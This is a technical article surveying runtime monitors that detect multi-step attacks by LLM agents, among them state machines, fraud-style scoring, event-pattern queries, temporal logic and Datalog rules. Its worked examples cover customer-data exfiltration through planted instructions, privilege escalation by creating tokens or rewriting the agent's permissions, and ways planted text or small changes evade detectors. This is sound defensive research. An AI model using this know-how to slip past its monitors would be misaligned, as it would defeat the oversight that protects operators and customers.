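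How much ClawSentry disrupts legitimate work depends on whether the skill is malicious. On 58 clean tasks with clean skills, agents that had completed every task without ClawSentry completed 98.7% with it. With malicious skills, task success fell by 5 to 15 percentage points, partly because the test had no operator and treated every deferred action as blocked. However, the test software gave ClawSentry a list of the files each task legitimately needed, which somebody would have to supply in a real deployment.

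The most relevant evidence on session scoring comes from tests of ClawSentry with individual components removed. On a 60-case sample, attacks succeeded 12.7% of the time against the full system, 23.7% without the inspection of skills, and 19.3% without the memory of denied actions. That memory belongs to the session, so the 6.6-point difference is some evidence that keeping state across calls helps, though the difference is only about four cases. Wang and colleagues didn't remove D₄, so it's unknown how much the cumulative part of the score contributes. In a separate comparison, attacks succeeded 58.3% of the time with no defence, 57.1% against a set of rules that check each call alone, and 8.6% against ClawSentry. ClawSentry differs from those rules in much more than its memory, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memory.

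Escalation kept the number of model reviews down. Of 8,310 actions, 1,036 went to the second level and 114 to the third, so model reviews amounted to 13.8% of the action count. That percentage excludes 689 inspections of skills, and Wang and colleagues give no delays in seconds. None of the attackers in either benchmark knew how ClawSentry works, so the results don't show how it would perform against an attacker who does.

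### A fraud detector for agent sessions

Instead of choosing weights by hand, a defender can have software learn them from labelled sessions. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Latency Fraud Detection Layer for Detecting Adversarial Interaction Patterns in LLM-Powered Agents*, took the method from payment fraud, where banks look at bursts of activity and new payees as well as at the single transaction. Their detector computes 42 features before each action:

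- 11 describe the current input, such as its length and suspicious keywords.
- 8 summarise the session, including retries, denied actions and the variety of tools used.
- 6 describe the proposed tool and whether it fits the request.
- 6 record untrusted content and sensitive resources in the context.
- 11 imitate fraud signals, such as accumulated tool risk, a new recipient, and the share of the last three turns that used a high-risk tool.

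XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, turns these features into a risk score. Two thresholds on that score determine whether the system allows an action, restricts it (for example, by asking for confirmation) or blocks it.

The detector counts turns rather than minutes. One feature is the number of turns between the first sensitive read and a later send to an outside destination, so the 18-minute pause in the theft would not change its value.

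Yu and colleagues generated 12,000 sessions from templates and tested on 2,400 of them, half of which were attacks. There were four types of attack: a sensitive read followed by an outside email, the same sequence preceded by harmless fetches, a steady rise from low-risk to high-risk tools, and several sensitive reads followed by one send. The detector judged each session at every turn, making about 6,000 judgments. The F1 scores in the results combine precision (the share of flagged cases that are attacks) and recall (the share of attacks that are flagged), and the best possible score is 1.

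| Detector | F1 | Attack sessions stopped | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | 0.40 | 68% | 0.4 ms |
| Language model, current turn only | 0.26 | 15% | 43 ms |
| Language model, last three turns | 0.71 | 77% | 43 ms |
| 42 features with XGBoost | 0.76 | 92% | 4.6 ms |

The language model in the comparison is Qwen3-4B, a small model that converts text into numbers for a simple classifier, so the test doesn't show how well a large model would judge a whole session. The gain from one turn to three is still striking, because the model is the same. The 42-feature detector has a recall of only 0.66 but stops 92% of attack sessions. These figures differ because every turn of an attack is labeled adversarial, including opening turns in which nothing suspicious has happened, but one correct warning before the damage is enough to stop the session.

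The fraud-style features contribute most to detection. In this round of tests, the detector stopped 87% of attack sessions using only those features, 76% without them, and 94% with all 42 features. Removing the six context features slightly improved the result, to 97%. The full detector has an F1 of 0.81 here and 0.76 in the main comparison, a difference Yu and colleagues don't explain.

Much of this may not carry over to a real company. Keyword rules stopped two thirds of the attacks, partly because sensitive file names appear in the text, so the templates must make many attacks fairly easy to recognise. The new-recipient feature may also work better in generated data than in a shop, where almost every customer who writes in is new. The generated sessions are already separated, so the test doesn't include errors from grouping events with the wrong time gap or key.

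### The same total in a different order

Suppose a customer reports a faulty kettle. The agent reads the ticket at 09:00 and replies to the customer at 09:01. At 09:02 it retrieves all customer records to find the other buyers, and at 09:20 it saves them to a file for the staff. Only the reply leaves the company. The session contains one bulk query, one file of sensitive data and one outside email, so with the shop's weights it scores 7 points, the same as the theft.

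Decay makes the problem worse. With the 30-minute half-life, the theft peaks at 5.6 points, while the harmless session peaks at 5.9 at 09:02 because its reply and query come a minute apart. Any threshold low enough to catch the theft therefore also flags the harmless session.

Yu and colleagues' feature for the turns between a sensitive read and a later send would separate the two sessions, because in the kettle case no send follows the read. But it encodes the order of only one pair of events, which the designers anticipated. To require the query, then the file, then the email, a detector has to track which of these steps the session has already reached.

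## State machines that describe known attacks

A finite state machine can track these steps with very little memory. For each session it stores only the current state, and each new event either moves it to another state or leaves it where it is. Formally, a machine is a tuple (Q, Σ, δ, q₀, F):

- Q is a finite set of states.
- Σ is the input alphabet, the finite set of event types that the machine distinguishes.
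- δ: Q × Σ → Q is the transition function, which gives the next state for every pair of state and event.
- q₀ is the start state.
- F is the set of alert states.

In an attack machine, each state represents how far an attack has progressed. The detector runs one copy of the machine per session, which for the shop means one per ticket.

### A machine for the stolen customer list

The shop's machine needs four event types. A bulk read is a query that returns many customers' records, a sensitive write saves those records to a file, an outside send goes to an address outside the company, and everything else is "other". The table gives δ, with the next state in each cell.

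| Current state | Bulk read | Sensitive write | Outside send | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Read | Start | Start | Start |
| Read | Read | Saved | Read | Read |
| Saved | Saved | Saved | **Alert** | Saved |
| Alert | Alert | Alert | Alert | Alert |

Three of the shop's sessions run through it as follows.

| Session | Events | State after each event |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | other, bulk read, sensitive write, outside send | Start, Read, Saved, Alert |
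| Manager's export | other, bulk read, sensitive write, outside send | Start, Read, Saved, Alert |
| Faulty kettle | other, outside send, bulk read, sensitive write | Start, Start, Read, Saved |

The kettle session scored as high as the theft when the detector only added up points, but it now raises no alert because its email came before the query. The 18-minute pause in the theft doesn't affect detection as long as the session stays open, because the machine doesn't track time. The email itself causes the move to Alert, so a detector that holds each call until the machine has processed it can still stop the email.

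The manager's export reaches Alert by the same path as the theft. The shop can separate them by adding an exception for authorised staff to the last transition, which then checks the event's user field. That may not be enough, because a manager's ticket can quote somebody else's message that contains planted instructions. A safer exception also requires the recipient's address to be on the shop's own list of suppliers. The theft then still triggers an alert but the export doesn't, though somebody has to keep the staff and supplier lists up to date.

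### A machine for privilege escalation

Suppose the shop also has a maintenance agent that deploys new versions of its website. An attack that gains wider rights through this agent might take four steps:

| Current state | Event | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The agent reads a configuration file | Configuration read |
| Configuration read | It reads a secret, such as a password or key | Secret read |
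| Secret read | It creates an access token with wider rights than its task allows | Token created |
| Token created | It makes a call under that token | **Alert** |

Any other event leaves the state unchanged. A new token has "wider rights" if it includes any right that was not granted for the task, so the event has to record the token's rights.

Almost every deployment reads a configuration and a key, so the first two steps are routine and an alert at "Secret read" would be nearly useless. By the final step, the agent is already using rights it shouldn't have. The best place to block is probably the creation of the token, where the detector can hold the call until a person approves it. Harmless work can also follow this sequence, because an administrator might ask the agent to replace an administrator's expiring token. An approved change request for that account would distinguish this work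 from an attack.

This machine covers only one way to gain rights. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) treats obtaining a credential and using it to escalate as separate stages. It also reports that escalation in personal AI agent systems often involves rewriting the policy that determines what the agent may execute. This produces no new token, so the machine also needs a transition from every state to Alert for any change to the agent's own permissions. A per-call check could enforce that rule just as well, because a single event triggers it.

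### STAT and the steps an attack cannot skip

State machines for known attacks date from the early 1990s. Porras's thesis (1993) described a break-in as a series of state changes that take a computer from the initial state the attack requires to a compromised one. His State Transition Analysis Tool (STAT) searched the audit trails of multi-user computers for these changes. STAT's rules described the effect of each step on the system, whereas comparable tools looked for the exact sequence of audit records that a known break-in leaves. Its diagrams contained only the events that must occur for the break-in to succeed. Ilgun (1993) built USTAT, the first STAT prototype for Unix, which ran on SunOS 4.1.1.

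By this standard, the shop's machine has one step too many. A theft doesn't require a file, so the machine would miss one in which the records never pass through the agent's working folder. The shop can fix this by changing one cell so that an outside send from Read also leads to Alert, which makes the Saved state unnecessary. But this change increases false alarms, since any reply to a customer after a bulk query now triggers an alert, even if it contains no records. In general, a machine that requires fewer steps detects more variants of an attack but also flags more legitimate work.

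In *STATL*, Eckmann, Vigna and Kemmerer (2002) turned the method into a general language for describing attacks. Their version of USTAT read 35 of the 125 types of audit record that Sun's system produced and translated them into 20 event types, much as a defender today maps tool names to classes. They wrote about 50 attack descriptions for Unix, Windows NT and network traffic. One of these detected every local buffer overflow attack they had considered, although such attacks differ in detail. They describe the results of a 1999 evaluation sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency, as very favourable, but give no detection rates.

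STATL also lets a machine move backwards. In one example, an attacker plants a file that would later let them log in without a password. If anyone deletes the file before the login program reads it, an "unwinding" transition returns the machine to its start state, since the attack can no longer succeed. Designers should use these transitions more carefully with agents, because deleting a file may not remove its contents from the text the model reads before each step. If the shop's agent deletes customers.csv, the machine should therefore go back to Read rather than to Start.

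### What a monitor can enforce

A detector that blocks calls has to decide from the run so far. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out which policies such a detector can enforce. He considered any mechanism that watches a program's steps and stops the program before a step that would break the policy.

His machines, which he called security automata, describe permitted runs. One of his examples forbids sending messages after reading a file. It has two states, "no file read" and "file read", and the second has no transition for a send. The monitor passes each step to the automaton before the program takes it, and stops the program if the automaton has no transition for that step. This automaton is essentially the two-step version of the shop's machine, with a missing transition in place of the alert state.

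Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which are policies of the form "this bad thing never happens". More precisely, a policy P, taken as the set of permitted runs, is a safety property if every forbidden run has a finite beginning that no continuation can put right:

σ ∉ P ⇒ there is an i such that, for every continuation τ, σ[..i]τ ∉ P

Here σ[..i] is the first i steps of the run σ. "The customer list is never emailed to an unapproved address" is a safety property, because once the email is sent, no later step can make the run acceptable. "Every customer eventually gets an answer" is not a safety property, because the answer may still come at any point, so a monitor can't enforce it by stopping the agent.

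To prevent exfiltration, the shop wants no information about its customers to reach an outsider, but Schneider showed that a monitor cannot enforce exactly this. Whether information flows from one place to another depends on what the program would have sent if the data had been different, and a single run doesn't contain that. A monitor can only enforce a substitute, such as "no outside send after a bulk read", which also rules out some harmless runs, including a short reply to the kettle customer after the query.

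Even some safety properties are unenforceable, because a monitor must be able to prevent the violation. Schneider's example is a limit in seconds on how long a user may wait for a resource, which a monitor cannot enforce because it cannot stop time. Basin and colleagues (2012) later refined his theory by separating the actions a monitor can block from those it can only observe. For an agent, a monitor can block a call that passes through a proxy but can only observe one that reaches it through a log.

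*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends the theory to agents whose tools have irreversible effects. Under the policy "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", a monitor that can delay actions could hold the payment until the confirmation arrives and then release both. A gate that must allow or block each call immediately can't do this. It can't reverse a payment it allowed if no confirmation follows, and blocking the payment also stops runs in which the confirmation would have followed.

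### Variables, guards and counters

Suppose the kettle session continues, and at 09:30 the agent emails the customer a return label. The original machine is in the Saved state, so it raises an alert, even though the attachment is unrelated to the customer list. The state indicates that some file contains customer records, but not which one. To check that the file sent is the file that was saved, a finite state machine would need a separate Saved state for every possible file name, and the number of possible names is unlimited.

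The usual repair is to give the machine variables. A transition can then have a guard, which is a condition that must hold before the machine moves, and an update, which changes a variable. The shop's last two transitions become:

- From Read to Saved, on a sensitive write to file x. Update: f := x.
- From Saved to Alert, on an outside send with attachment y. Guard: y = f, and the export is not authorised.

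The return label fails the guard, so it raises no alert. The escalation machine needs the same fix because its last step depends on whether the agent is using the token it just created. The shop can check this by storing the token's identifier.

The machine in Eckmann and colleagues' login example uses a variable to store the file's inode, the number by which Unix identifies a file. It then requires the login program to read the file with that number. If an attacker writes three suspicious files, STATL creates three copies of the machine, each with its own variable, and every unfinished copy takes up memory.

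A single stored name still isn't enough if the agent copies the file before sending it. *Tether* (2026), which presents a policy engine for monitoring agents, gives an example policy for this case in a language called Dogwood. The policy forbids uploading any file that was copied from a given sensitive file and not rewritten since. To enforce this, the monitor has to maintain a set of file names, adding a name when the agent makes a copy and removing it when the agent rewrites that copy. The policy relies on separate tools for writing and copying. A second Dogwood policy, for a general shell tool where each event is a command string, only approximates the same rule.

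Totals are also hard to track with finite memory. A machine can count up to a fixed limit by using one state for each value, but a cap of 10 million bytes would need about 10 million states. If the rule compares two totals that can grow without limit, such as bytes sent and bytes received, no finite number of states is enough. Adding a counter solves both problems. Schneider's automata may have infinitely many states, so his theory covers variables and counters. He didn't consider the finite memory of real computers a practical obstacle, because the security policies in use needed only modest storage.

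Ray applies counters to an assistant that makes payments. The policy caps the total it may transfer to any one recipient in a day, and the monitor keeps one counter for each combination of recipient k and day d. It allows a transfer of amount v only if

spent(k, d) + v ≤ c

where c is the cap. These counters only go up, which makes the policy easier to analyse. With two counters that can also go down, no algorithm can decide in general whether a policy is trivial. For a restricted class of policies with rising counters, which includes spending caps, an algorithm can.

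None of these additions helps when a rule depends on what a text means. Ray's assistant also has a rule against emailing personal information to unapproved recipients. The monitor can check the recipient against a list, but a person or software has to judge whether the text contains personal information, and any software that does so will make mistakes. Ray's guarantee therefore assumes that such judgments are correct.

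### ChainWatch

ChainWatch, the design by Narayan and colleagues mentioned earlier, has the detector infer the stage of an attack instead of assuming that an event determines it. The design defines six stages, each with features that a proxy could observe. Narayan and colleagues call it a design specification and describe no working system.

| Stage | Signs in the calls and responses |
|---|---|
| 1. Reconnaissance | Requests for the list of tools, sparse arguments, rapid trials of different tools |
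| 2. Trust building | Harmless patterns, low sensitivity, no calls across servers |
| 3. Injection | Instructions in a tool's output, output that doesn't fit the tool's description |
| 4. Escalation | Reads followed by writes, rising sensitivity |
| 5. Lateral movement | Calls across servers, changes to MCP configuration, new agents |
| 6. Exfiltration | Reads followed by network calls, messages that carry data |

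ChainWatch would convert each call into 20 numbers. Five encode the tool's class, and one scores the sensitivity of the arguments. Four describe data flow, such as whether the call uses the output of an earlier one. Three give the interval since the last call, the recent call rate and the age of the session. The remaining seven come from the tool's response and cover signs such as instruction-like text, an unusual volume of data and a change in the tool's definition.

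A hidden Markov model then assigns a stage to each call. Such a model assumes that a process moves through states that nobody can observe directly, and that each state produces observable data with certain probabilities. Narayan and colleagues write it as λ = (S, Σ, A, B, π). S is the set of six stages, and Σ is now the set of possible 20-number vectors. A contains the probability of moving from each stage to each other stage, B gives the probability of each vector in each stage, and π gives the probabilities for the first call. For stages s₁, …, sₙ and vectors v₁, …, vₙ, the joint probability is

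P(s, v) = π(s₁) · B(v₁ | s₁) · ∏ₜ₌₂ⁿ A(sₜ | sₜ₋₁) · B(vₜ | sₜ)

and a standard method, the Viterbi algorithm, finds the sequence of stages that makes this largest.

An example with invented numbers shows how transition probabilities and call features combine. Suppose a session is certainly in stage 2, and the model gives probabilities of 0.6 for staying there, 0.3 for moving to stage 3 and 0.1 for moving to stage 4. The next call's feature vector has a probability of 0.02 in stage 2, 0.01 in stage 3 and 0.2 in stage 4. The products are 0.012, 0.003 and 0.020, so stage 4 is the most likely, at 57%. The move to stage 4 was unlikely, but the call's features are much more probable in that stage than in the others. If they had fit stage 4 slightly less well, stage 2 would have been the most likely.

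All six states are stages of an attack, so the model has no state for ordinary work. It has to label every call in a harmless session as an attack stage, mostly "trust building". Narayan and colleagues also make forward moves more probable than backward ones. Heinzl and Nissl point out that stage orders of this kind are design choices, and that the tactics in ATT&CK, the widely used catalogue of attacker behaviour, aren't meant to be read as a linear sequence.

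Five rules check the stage labels and features of the last ten calls. Narayan and colleagues chose ten because the documented attacks they draw on took four to seven calls.

| Rule | Condition | Response |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Reconnaissance, then directly access to sensitive data | Warning |
| R2 | Sensitive data flows while the session uses two or more servers | Warning |
| R3 | A read at a high stage, then within five calls a network call that carries the data | Critical alert, call blocked |
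| R4 | A jump of two or more stages | Warning |
| R5 | A change to configuration at stage 4 or later | Critical alert, call blocked |

R4 fits poorly with the model that supplies its input. Narayan and colleagues assign a low probability to jumps of more than two stages, so the model will tend to smooth away the largest jumps that R4 is supposed to detect. Two of their five scenarios contain a three-stage jump.

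In Narayan and colleagues' financial-fraud scenario, the banking example mentioned earlier, the agent checks the balance (stage 1), lists the payees (stage 2), adds a payee (stage 4) and transfers the money (stage 6). The move from stage 2 to stage 4 triggers R4 at the third call. They say that R3 then blocks the transfer, but R3 requires a read at a high stage, and this session has reads only at stages 1 and 2. As written, the rules would produce only warnings, even if the transfer were classed as a network call.

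A legitimate payment to a new payee requires the same calls as the fraud. If a customer asks the agent to pay a new plumber, the agent has to check the balance, look for the plumber among the payees, add him and transfer the money. The order and the tool classes are the same, so ChainWatch would warn about this payment too, and a looser version of R3 that caught the fraud would also block it. The two payments differ in where the account number came from and whether the customer asked for the payment.

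The third scenario has a similar inconsistency. A compromised messaging server changes a tool's definition and then redirects the victim's messages. Narayan and colleagues claim that this attack triggers a critical alert, but the only rule they name is R4, which issues warnings. The other three scenarios are consistent with the rules as written.

All five scenarios are attacks, and Narayan and colleagues assigned the feature values by hand for illustration. They haven't estimated the model's probabilities from data because they found no benchmark with suitable labelled sessions. ChainWatch thus has no measured detection rate or false-positive rate. They expect that R2 in particular could raise false alarms in companies whose ordinary work spans several services.

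### Sequence rules on recorded runs

Measured rates exist for simpler rules. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) wrote five rules that each require an approval before a risky action: deleting things, disabling protections, making payments, sending data out, or operating or reconfiguring devices. They used a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and time, but a two-state machine ("approved" and "not approved") could express each rule. They applied the rules to recorded runs without running any agent.

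The rules flagged 71.8% of the 483 STAC attack chains and 70.1% of 1,931 successful attacks on GPT-4o in AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. In 52.4% of those AgentDojo attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call. But the rules also flagged 29.3% of AgentDojo's 123 harmless runs, which is far too many for automatic blocking. Kekatos and colleagues suggest using rules like these to select runs for human review.

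The AgentDojo figures are a poor measure of the value of memory because the benchmark's records contain no approvals. The machine never leaves "not approved", so every risky action triggers an alert, whatever came before it. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a list of keywords would have given the same results. The effect is clearest in the banking tasks, where the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs. Cases like the plumber's payment are evidently not rare, though the benchmark has only about 30 harmless runs for each type of work.

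Rules that also checked where a payee or recipient came from were better at separating attacks from legitimate work, but an attacker who can plant text in what the agent reads may be able to make a false payee look familiar. In the tests, planted text defeated a simple version of the check in 94–99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Kekatos and colleagues prevented this by accepting a payee only if it came from the lookup that was supposed to supply it, which neither reduced detection nor added false alarms. For the shop, the printing firm's address should count as known because a query to the supplier list returned it, not because it appears in the ticket. The supplier list must also be correct. *Agenra* (2026), which describes a language for such authorisation rules, warns that a compromised directory can return the wrong address even when the monitor follows its lookup rule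 correctly.

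## Matching patterns of order, time and shared data

The shop's state machine needed variables and guards to check that the emailed file was the one the agent had saved. Writing such machines by hand is slow and error-prone. With complex event processing (CEP), a defender instead writes the pattern as a short query. An engine turns the query into a machine and runs it over the stream of events.

CEP grew out of research in the 1990s, notably David Luckham's Rapide project at Stanford University. A complex event is one that no single record shows, such as a theft that a detector infers from a query, a file and an email. SASE, an influential engine, came from the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Gyllstrom, Wu and colleagues list its main features in *SASE* as sequence, absence, repetition, conditions on event fields and a sliding time window. *Efficient Pattern Matching over Event Streams*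 (Agrawal, Diao and colleagues, 2008) then precisely defined an extended version of SASE's query language by translating each query into an automaton.

### Six operators

| Operator | Typical notation | Example at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence | SEQ(A, B) | A bulk query, then an outside email |
| Choice | A ∪ B | An outside email or a web upload |
| Repetition | A+ | One or more customer queries |
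| Absence | SEQ(A, !B, C) | A bulk query and an outside email with no approval between them |
| Time limit | WITHIN 30 minutes | The email follows the query within half an hour |
| Equality | a.file = b.file | The agent sends the same file that it saved |

Matching repeated events is more useful when the query can also total their values. A rule can require one or more customer lookups that together return more than 1,000 records, so it can detect forty small lookups as well as one large one. A query can also compare each repeated event with the one before it. Agrawal and colleagues use this to trace contaminated food through shipments, each leaving from the place the previous one reached. A defender could trace customer records through a series of file copies in the same way.

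Another of their queries detects shoplifting by looking for an item that leaves a shelf and passes the exit within 12 hours, with no reading at the register in between. All the readings must carry the same tag number. An unapproved export has the same structure.

The time limit applies to each match separately, so unlike the tumbling windows described earlier, it has no fixed boundaries that could split an attack. *On Load Shedding in Complex Event Processing* (2013) gives an example with a limit of 5 time units. An A at time 1 matches a C at time 3 but not a C at time 8, while an A at time 6 matches the C at time 8.

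### The theft as a query

In readable pseudocode, the pattern for the customer-list theft is:

```
PATTERN  bulk_read r, then sensitive_write w, then outside_send s
WHERE    r, w and s belong to the same session
         and s.attachment = w.file
WITHIN   30 minutes
```

Like the machine with a guard, this pattern matches the theft but not the return label from the faulty-kettle session.

SQL, the standard database language, has a clause called MATCH_RECOGNIZE for patterns of this kind:

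```
SELECT *
FROM agent_events MATCH_RECOGNIZE (
  PARTITION BY session_id
  ORDER BY event_time
  MEASURES r.event_time AS read_time, s.event_time AS send_time
  AFTER MATCH SKIP PAST LAST ROW
  PATTERN (r x*? w y*? s)
  DEFINE
    r AS r.event_class = 'bulk_read',
    w AS w.event_class = 'sensitive_write',
    s AS s.event_class = 'outside_send'
         AND s.attachment = w.file_name
         AND s.event_time <= r.event_time + INTERVAL '30' MINUTE
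)
```

The variables x and y have no definition, so they match any event. Without them, the clause would match only events that are adjacent within the session. The mark `*?` means "as few as possible, including none".

Many companies would write the rule for their central log system, known as a SIEM (security information and event management) system. Sigma is an open format for such rules, which other software translates into the query language of each SIEM. The defender first writes one rule for each kind of event and then a correlation rule that combines them:

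```
title: Customer list sent outside
correlation:
  type: temporal_ordered
  rules:
    - bulk_customer_read
    - sensitive_file_write
    - outside_send
  group-by:
    - session_id
  timespan: 30m
```

This version is less precise because the group-by list applies to all three events. It can require a common session but can't link only the last two events by file name, so the return label at 09:30, 28 minutes after the bulk query, triggers a false alert. The shop could drop the first step and group the other two by both session and file, but the rule would then no longer check how the agent obtained the data.

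Elastic's Event Query Language (EQL) also supports ordered sequences with a maximum time span. Heinzl and Nissl note that the published specifications of Sigma and EQL describe matching in prose, with no mathematical definition for checking implementations. They also cite an analysis in which small changes to commands or process attributes evaded many public Sigma rules. Rules that match labels such as "sensitive write" should be less fragile than rules that match exact command text, provided the labels are correct.

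### Partial matches and skipped events

A partial match is a pattern for which only the first events have arrived. *hSPICE* (2020), a study of how overloaded engines can drop events, defines it as a running instance of the pattern's state machine. In the automaton of Agrawal and colleagues, each instance also stores the events it has selected in a buffer. The bulk query at 09:01 starts an instance and is added to its buffer, followed by the file at 09:02. The email at 09:20 completes the match. If no email had arrived by 09:31, the engine could have discarded the instance.

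The engine also needs a policy on which events it may skip. Suppose that after the bulk query the agent looks up a catalogue page and saves a summary of the records as summary.csv. It then saves customers.csv and emails that file to an outside address. Agrawal and colleagues describe four policies, only one of which detects this theft.

| Policy | What the engine may skip | Result |
|---|---|---|
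| Strict contiguity | Nothing | Missed because of the catalogue lookup |
| Partition contiguity | Events from other sessions | Missed for the same reason |
| Skip till next match | Irrelevant events only | Missed because the engine selects summary.csv |
| Skip till any match | Relevant events too | Detected |

With skip till next match, the engine must select the first event that fits the next step. It therefore selects summary.csv and waits for an email with that file attached. With skip till any match, the engine copies the partial match whenever a relevant event arrives, and one copy selects the event while the other ignores it. The copy that ignored summary.csv can then select customers.csv when the agent saves it. The SQL query also finds this theft, because x can match the first file.

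These policies don't have the same effect in every engine. *Foundations of Complex Event Processing* (2017) notes that skip till next match is defined by a greedy algorithm and proposes a mathematical definition instead. *Complex Event Recognition with Symbolic Register Transducers* (2024) excluded two engines from a speed test because they returned the wrong matches for repetition under skip till any match. SASE returned too many, and Flink's CEP library missed some. A defender who moves a rule to another engine should therefore replay recorded attacks and ordinary sessions through the new engine first.

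A detector can also miss a repeated attempt because of where the engine resumes searching after a match. According to EsperTech's documentation, Esper's MATCH_RECOGNIZE resumes after the last event of the match by default. If the detector blocks the theft's email and the agent tries again, the second attempt matches nothing, because the engine has already moved past the query and the file. A blocking detector needs either Esper's option to return all matches, including overlapping ones, or a separate record that the session has already reached the last step.

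### What repetition costs

Suppose an agent reads 20 sensitive files and then sends one message outside. The pattern "read then send" has 20 matches, one for each read. The pattern "one or more reads, then send" has far more if every subset of the reads counts, as it does under skip till any match. Each read is either in the subset or not, and the subset can't be empty, so the number of matches is

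2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575

and one more read would double it. *Join Query Optimization Techniques for Complex Event Processing Applications* (2018) derives the same formula for the partial matches that an engine creates. Under skip till next match, each read starts one instance that collects all later reads, so there are only 20 matches.

Matching long sequences takes a lot of memory and computation even without repetition. *Efficient Detection of Complex Event Patterns Using Lazy Chain Automata* (2016) gives an example in which two events of type *a*, two of type *b* and one of type *c* produce four matches for the sequence *a*, *b*, *c*. With ten events for each of three steps, an engine may hold a thousand combinations while it waits for a fourth step. The lazy method reduces this number by starting from the rarest event type, whatever its position in the pattern. If outside sends are rare,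 the engine stores the reads in a list and combines them only when a send arrives.

All 1,048,575 matches describe the same incident, so an analyst needs only one alert. *On Complexity and Optimization of Expensive Queries in Complex Event Processing* (Zhang, Diao and Immerman, 2014) separates the search for matches from the construction of each result. Many matches can then share the same search, which reduces the computation from exponential to polynomial. To decide whether any read preceded a send by at most 30 minutes, the shop's detector needs only the time of the latest read. To check a limit on the total number of records, it needs the record count and time of each read in the past 30 minutes.

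### When absence is certain

A rule that requires the absence of an event may look backwards or forwards in time. If the shop wants an alert when an outside email goes out with no approval in the preceding ten minutes, the detector can decide as soon as the email is sent. If it wants an alert when a bulk query gets no approval within the next ten minutes, the detector has to wait for that period to end. For the query at 09:01, it can decide at 09:11, or at 09:13 if approval records can arrive up to two minutes late.

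This alert would have come before the theft's email, but only because the agent happened to pause for 18 minutes. If the email had followed at 09:05, the detector would have had to hold it for several minutes or let it go. The better design for blocking runs the check at the harmful step. It holds the email, looks back for an earlier approval, and blocks the email if there is none.

A record that seems to be missing may still arrive late, so a detector that blocks calls should get approvals directly from the approval system. If it reads them from a log that lags by a minute, it will block people who have just received permission.

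Few published detectors state how late a record may be. Heinzl and Nissl examined the full texts of 160 papers, mostly on intrusion detection and investigation for ordinary computers. None gives a numeric limit on how far apart synchronised clocks may be. Of 52 papers on detectors that read records from the host, four describe a condition on the order of the input, and none specifies when its conclusions still hold if records are late or missing. Of 38 papers on more recent detectors, 28 assume the records can be trusted or exclude tampering from their scope. Heinzl and Nissl assessed each paper once, with help from AI systems and without an independent second reader, so individual counts may be slightly off. The general gap is probably real, and detectors for agents have it too.

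### Temporal-logic monitors

Temporal logic is another way to write backward-looking rules. Its past-time operator O, read as "once", is true if something has happened before. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, applies it to an agent that responds to computer incidents. The agent may repair a system only with a recent approval and a recent checkpoint, which is a saved state it can return to:

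remediate ⇒ (O≤6 approval ∧ O≤3 checkpoint)

The subscripts limit how many steps back the approval and the checkpoint can be. Ferrando's software, AgenticRV, passes each tool call to such a monitor before the call runs. A second monitor, written as ordinary code, checks the destination and content of outgoing reports.

He tested the two monitors on seven scripted sequences of actions, with no language model choosing the steps. The sequences contained 34 tool decisions, of which 6 were unsafe.

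| Active monitors | Unsafe calls that ran | Safe calls blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 0 of 28 |
| Temporal monitor only | 2 of 6 | 0 of 28 |
| Content monitor only | 2 of 6 | 0 of 28 |
| Both | 0 of 6 | 0 of 28 |

The temporal monitor missed a report to an unapproved destination and a secret that the software had labelled as harmless. The content monitor missed a repair with no approval and another with an outdated approval. Ferrando built the cases to need both monitors, so the perfect score shows that the two can work together but does not measure how often they would detect attacks in practice. He also ran the system with a small language model, but only once in each of four scenarios.

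A second test shows the effect of grouping events badly. Its rule was that an approval for one incident must not authorise a report about another. When the monitors kept a separate history for each incident, they blocked all six unsafe reports and allowed both safe ones. When Ferrando removed the incident identifier, one unsafe report went through on another incident's approval. When he kept the identifier but gave the temporal monitor only MCP events, it blocked both safe reports because it never received the approvals, which the agent's framework had recorded.

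The limits of six and three are in steps, not minutes. If an operator filters out routine events to save work, fewer steps separate an approval from a repair, so an old approval counts as recent. A defender who changes the filter therefore has to check the limits again.

Ferrando also distinguishes attempts from effects. The Alert state in the shop's machine is permanent, so a detector that blocks every call in that state would refuse all further work on the ticket, even a harmless apology. A permanent state suits an audit record or a task that the owner wants to stop. To block calls in other cases, he recommends checking whether the current call is acceptable given what has actually happened. In his tests, the agent could send a clean report after the monitors had rejected one that contained a secret. Resetting the monitor after each rejection would be a mistake, because it could erase the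 record of an approval or its withdrawal.

He proves that such a gate prevents all unsafe effects under four conditions. Every effect must pass through the gate, the gate must check and release calls one at a time, it must reject every unsafe call, and a rejection or failure must stop the call. Agents that make several calls at once can easily break the second condition. If two payments arrive together and the gate checks both before it records either, it may approve both even though their sum exceeds a daily cap.

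The extra delay is small. On a laptop, a protected tool call took 0.30 milliseconds with no monitors and 1.17 milliseconds with eight. These monitors did no real work, so the figures cover only the delay from the surrounding software.

### Datalog rules over event graphs

When an agent works on two tickets at once, the order of the log doesn't show which event led to which. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, therefore record events as a graph, in which links connect each event to the earlier ones that may have influenced it. Their software, FORGE, checks each action against rules in Datalog, a language for deriving new facts from stored ones. For the shop, such rules could be:

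```
Untrusted(e) :- CustomerText(e).
Untrusted(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), Untrusted(d).
Sensitive(e) :- CustomerRecords(e).
Sensitive(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), Sensitive(d).
Deny(a)      :- OutsideSend(a), Untrusted(a), Sensitive(a).
```

The sign `:-` means "if", and a comma means "and". The second and fourth rules refer to themselves, so both labels spread along any number of links. In the theft, the email depends on the file, which depends on the query, which depends on the stranger's ticket. The email therefore receives both labels, and the last rule blocks it. The manager's export passes because a staff ticket is not customer text.

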